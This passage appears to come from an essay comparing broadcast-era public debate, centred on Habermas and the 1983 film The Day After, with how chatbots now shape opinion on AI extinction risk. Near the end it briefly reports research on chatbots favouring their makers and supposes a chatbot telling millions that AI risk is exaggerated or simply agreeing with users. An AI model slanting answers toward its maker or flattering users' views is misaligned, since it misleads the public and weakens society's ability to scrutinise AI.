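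Habermas (2022) views professional journalism more favorably than he did sixty years earlier. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, he contrasts broadcasting, in which known editors address an anonymous audience, with platforms, on which anyone can be an author. He sees something democratic in this, but thinks people have to learn to be authors, just as they had to learn to read after the invention of printing. Until they do, he hypothesizes, some will retreat into "semi-public" spheres, where like-minded people confirm one another's views and stop seeing the national debate as including everyone. He acknowledges that the data to test this are lacking.

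Habermas wrote this essay before the release of ChatGPT, and its idea of a semi-public sphere doesn't fit chatbots well, because such a sphere contains other people. Someone who discusses extinction only with a chatbot meets neither a like-minded group nor a human opponent there. The chatbot might present the opposing case, as an editor would, or it might agree with them, as a like-minded group would.

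Critics of the 1962 book object that the earlier public was neither open nor especially rational. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser pointed out that women and people without property had little access to it, and that its clubs trained men who were preparing to govern. Excluded groups formed their own publics, which she called counterpublics. If she is right, there have always been several publics, so the overlapping ones around AI are not a sign of decay.

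The coffee-house newspapers were also fiercely partisan, so media with a stake in the argument are as old as the political press. In the chapter *Political Functions of the Public Sphere*, Habermas names Jonathan Swift's *Examiner* and Daniel Defoe's *Review* among the papers that Londoners discussed, and he notes that the leading press was never in the opposition's hands in those first years.

Predictions about new media also have a poor record. In the early 1940s, American social scientists expected to find that radio propaganda easily misled people, but they found that people were hard to persuade, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*. The paper's title suggests that this conclusion understated the media's influence. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) quotes observers who expected television to broaden democracy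 and give all Americans a clearer understanding of the issues. By 1960, 87% of American households had a television, but political participation fell sharply in the following decades.

### *The Day After*

The nearest thing to a test of what broadcasting could do with an existential risk was the American network ABC's showing of *The Day After* on the evening of Sunday 20 November 1983. The film is about a nuclear attack and the people of Lawrence, Kansas, who live through it. About 100 million people watched, more than half of all American adults, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, a history of the broadcast (Overpeck, 2012). The film was on in 46% of homes with a television, and in 62% of homes that were watching anything at the time.

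Campaigners on both sides expected the film to change people's minds. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. Conservatives feared that the film would cause panic or turn viewers against nuclear deterrence, and the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for the other side. The White House was worried too, and Hopkins (1983) predicted in *The Day After*, a memo to one of President Reagan's senior advisers, that the film could have a "significant effect on public opinion". The row attracted tens of millions more viewers than anyone expected.

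Right after the film, ABC interviewed the Secretary of State, George Shultz, and then broadcast a live debate whose panel included Henry Kissinger and the astronomer Carl Sagan. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. Psychiatrists had warned against watching alone, and doctors had cleared their schedules to help distraught viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

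Viewers of *The Day After* had few ways to respond. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'* that ABC received 1,075 calls immediately after the film, 662 supporting it and 393 criticising it. That is about one call for every 93,000 viewers.

### What did the film change?

The film changed policy views very little. Crossen, Smith and colleagues conducted random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. *Before and after the day after* (1986) reported no transformation in views of nuclear war or weapons. Support for Reagan rose, although many people had expected the film to discredit his policies. Shultz's interview may have contributed, because he told viewers that the film showed why the United States had a policy of deterrence.

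Support for a freeze did not rise either, but it had little room to rise, since polls had found by 1982 that as many as eight in ten Americans supported one. Viewers also interpreted the film in line with opinions they already held. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families. Both saw the film as an argument against deterrence, but one called it propaganda and the other called it a slap in the face to complacent people.

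Beliefs about the danger hardly changed. In polls collected by Powell (2023) in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60% in December, after the film. Just under 40% thought nuclear war was likely in 1983, about the same as the year before, though Powell had to average questions that asked about different periods.

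Nuclear war probably did become a more prominent concern for Americans. In a December survey, 18% named a concern related to nuclear war as the country's top problem, while 52% still named the economy. The 18% was twice the average for 1983, but this comparison is rough because the surveys used different wording.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) provides better evidence. It surveyed households two weeks before the film and questioned the same people again afterwards. It found substantial changes in how salient nuclear war was to people and how they felt about it, which polls about government policy had missed. People became less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war, less inclined to want to survive one, and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities,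 especially if they had watched the film.

Many of these changes occurred among viewers and non-viewers alike. Schofield and Pavelchak think the controversy around the film reached people who had not watched it. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union also walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have made everyone think about nuclear war. *Messages received*, a study of media exposure, describes this as a general problem with following public opinion over time, since the effects of coverage are usually impossible to separate from those of the events.

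The film, which half the country watched on one night, seems to have made people think about nuclear war more and feel more depressed about it, without changing what they wanted the government to do. A researcher who had asked only about policy would have concluded that the film had no effect.

Lowry concludes in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, a CNN retrospective, that the film almost surely helped hasten the end of the Cold War. This claim depends mainly on the film's effect on Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and four years later signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan continued to deploy missiles in Europe, and he wanted faster research on a space-based defence against nuclear attack, which was not what the freeze movement had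 hoped he would conclude. The film may have influenced Reagan, but that would not show that it formed a public.

### How did people live with the nuclear threat?

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of how Americans thought about nuclear war. She compared the average citizen to a friend who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, rarely thinks about it and carries on as normal. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Some 77% supported a mutual nuclear freeze, but most people did nothing about it, not even signing a petition.

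Fiske concluded that people seldom worried about nuclear war, yet 60% told pollsters that they worried about it "a lot". A 1981 *Newsweek* poll helps to explain the discrepancy. Only 18% said that they frequently thought and worried about nuclear war, while 47% said that they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. Both groups could truthfully say that they were worried when a pollster raised the subject.

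Americans' views on extinction from AI in 2026 seem similar to earlier views on nuclear war. Many people say extinction is possible and large majorities support precautions, but few act. Broadcasting made nuclear war vivid, with photographs of Hiroshima and a prime-time film, yet most people still put it out of their minds. Worry about AI could therefore lead to little action even without chatbots and personalised feeds.

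### A slower controversy

Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who proposed *The Day After*, got the idea from *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. *The China Syndrome* opened in cinemas in March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, and became associated with the protests that followed.

Opinion on nuclear power shifted over years. In the mid-1970s, most Americans told pollsters that they favoured building more nuclear power stations, and by the late 1980s most were against it. The years between included Three Mile Island, the Chernobyl disaster and long local disputes over particular sites. People who live near a power station can attend a hearing, sue or vote, but a nuclear war has no equivalent group of local residents before it starts.

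People who object to an AI data centre resemble those who fought a local nuclear reactor, and they have already won votes. People who fear extinction from AI are closer to the nuclear freeze movement, which had overwhelming support in polls but no local decision to contest. The difference in what they fear seems to matter more than which media they use, since both groups get their news from much the same places.

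### Do people still share the same news?

The decline of the printed press is the best-measured difference between the old media and the new. Printed newspapers and magazines reached 60% of Germans in 2005 and 22% in 2020, according to figures Habermas cites. Among people aged 14 to 29, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Some of this reading has moved online, but Germans spent an average of only six minutes a day on digital newspapers and magazines.

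Broadcasting has held up much better. In a survey of European Union countries at the end of 2019, 77% of people named television as a main source of national political news, compared with 20% for social media. More people have moved online since then, but the shared audience has not disappeared.

News about AI can still reach most of a country. In September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the calls for a slowdown, a larger share than watched *The Day After* in 1983. The two figures aren't equivalent, because following a story takes much less effort than watching a film. The larger change is that the 1983 viewers all saw the same film, while people in 2026 encountered the warnings in thousands of different articles, videos and chats.

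A shared broadcast also gives people something specific to argue about. Kissinger and Sagan could disagree on air about *The Day After* because they and their viewers had just watched it. If a chatbot tells a million people that the danger from AI is exaggerated, each in slightly different words, critics have no single programme to point to. They have to audit the chatbot's answers, which takes much longer than watching a programme. It is plausible but untested that this makes it harder for a society to correct mistakes about AI risk.

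### Has the medium ever been the danger before?

A chatbot that answers questions about AI risk is an example of the technology that people fear. Television once came close to this situation. General Electric, which designed and built nuclear reactors, bought NBC's parent company in 1986 and controlled the network until early 2011. It still owned 49% of the business that March, when reactors of its design melted down at Fukushima in Japan, so NBC's journalists were reporting on a danger from a part-owner's product.

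Radio is another precedent, because researchers in the 1940s feared the medium itself, and a listener could have heard a warning about radio propaganda on the radio.

Chatbots still differ from broadcasting in two ways. When General Electric owned NBC, the network's journalists had professional reasons to report bad news about their owner's reactors, even if they also had reasons not to. No journalist checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. A chatbot's answer is also a sample of the product, unlike a news report about a reactor. A fluent, sensible answer may make AI seem more impressive or less frightening to the user, regardless of its content.

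Finke and Casper have measured how much chatbots favour their makers, but nobody seems to have tested whether people form a different view of AI risk because an AI answered them. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same text and telling a random half that a journalist wrote it and the other half that a chatbot did.

### Is a chatbot just a very busy canvasser?

Private, tailored persuasion existed long before chatbots. Political campaigns have long sent canvassers door to door to adapt their arguments to whoever answers, and friends and opinion leaders have always done the same. Like chatbot conversations, these exchanges leave no public record.

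The scale is new. Suppose a canvasser has 30 conversations a day. A million conversations would take:

1,000,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33,000 days of work

A popular chatbot can hold a million conversations in a day, while a campaign with 1,000 canvassers would need over a month to hold that many. Only a small share of the chatbot's conversations will be about AI risk.

Canvassers' errors also partly cancel out, while a single chatbot's bias reaches all its users. Such a chatbot combines a broadcaster's reach with the privacy of a doorstep conversation, which no older medium did.

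A canvasser comes to the door to persuade, while most chatbots respond when someone asks a question and, unlike the models in most persuasion experiments, have no instructions to persuade anyone. Ordinary chats about AI risk do differ from canvassing in scale and could have a large effect on public opinion, but that effect has not been established.

### Are chatbots replacing the older media?

Only about one person in ten uses a chatbot for news each week, so claims that chatbots have already replaced journalism are exaggerated. Most people still hear about AI risk through several media. For example, someone might hear about Amodei's essay on the radio, watch a video that mocks it, ask a chatbot whether he has a point and then discuss it with their sister.

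Chatbots also depend on journalism. A model can explain what happened at Hugging Face only because somebody investigated the attack and published the details. Habermas similarly thinks television still takes its main topics and positions from the leading newspapers. If reporters ignore a danger, chatbots will have less information about it too.

Chatbots that summarize the news could weaken the newspapers they depend on. Habermas describes newspapers cutting staff after losing readers and advertisers to online services that offer free information. A reader who gets a good summary from a chatbot has even less reason to visit the newspaper that paid for the reporting. Publishers may recover some of the lost revenue by selling their articles to AI companies, but they would then depend on those companies for income while reporting on the dangers of AI products.
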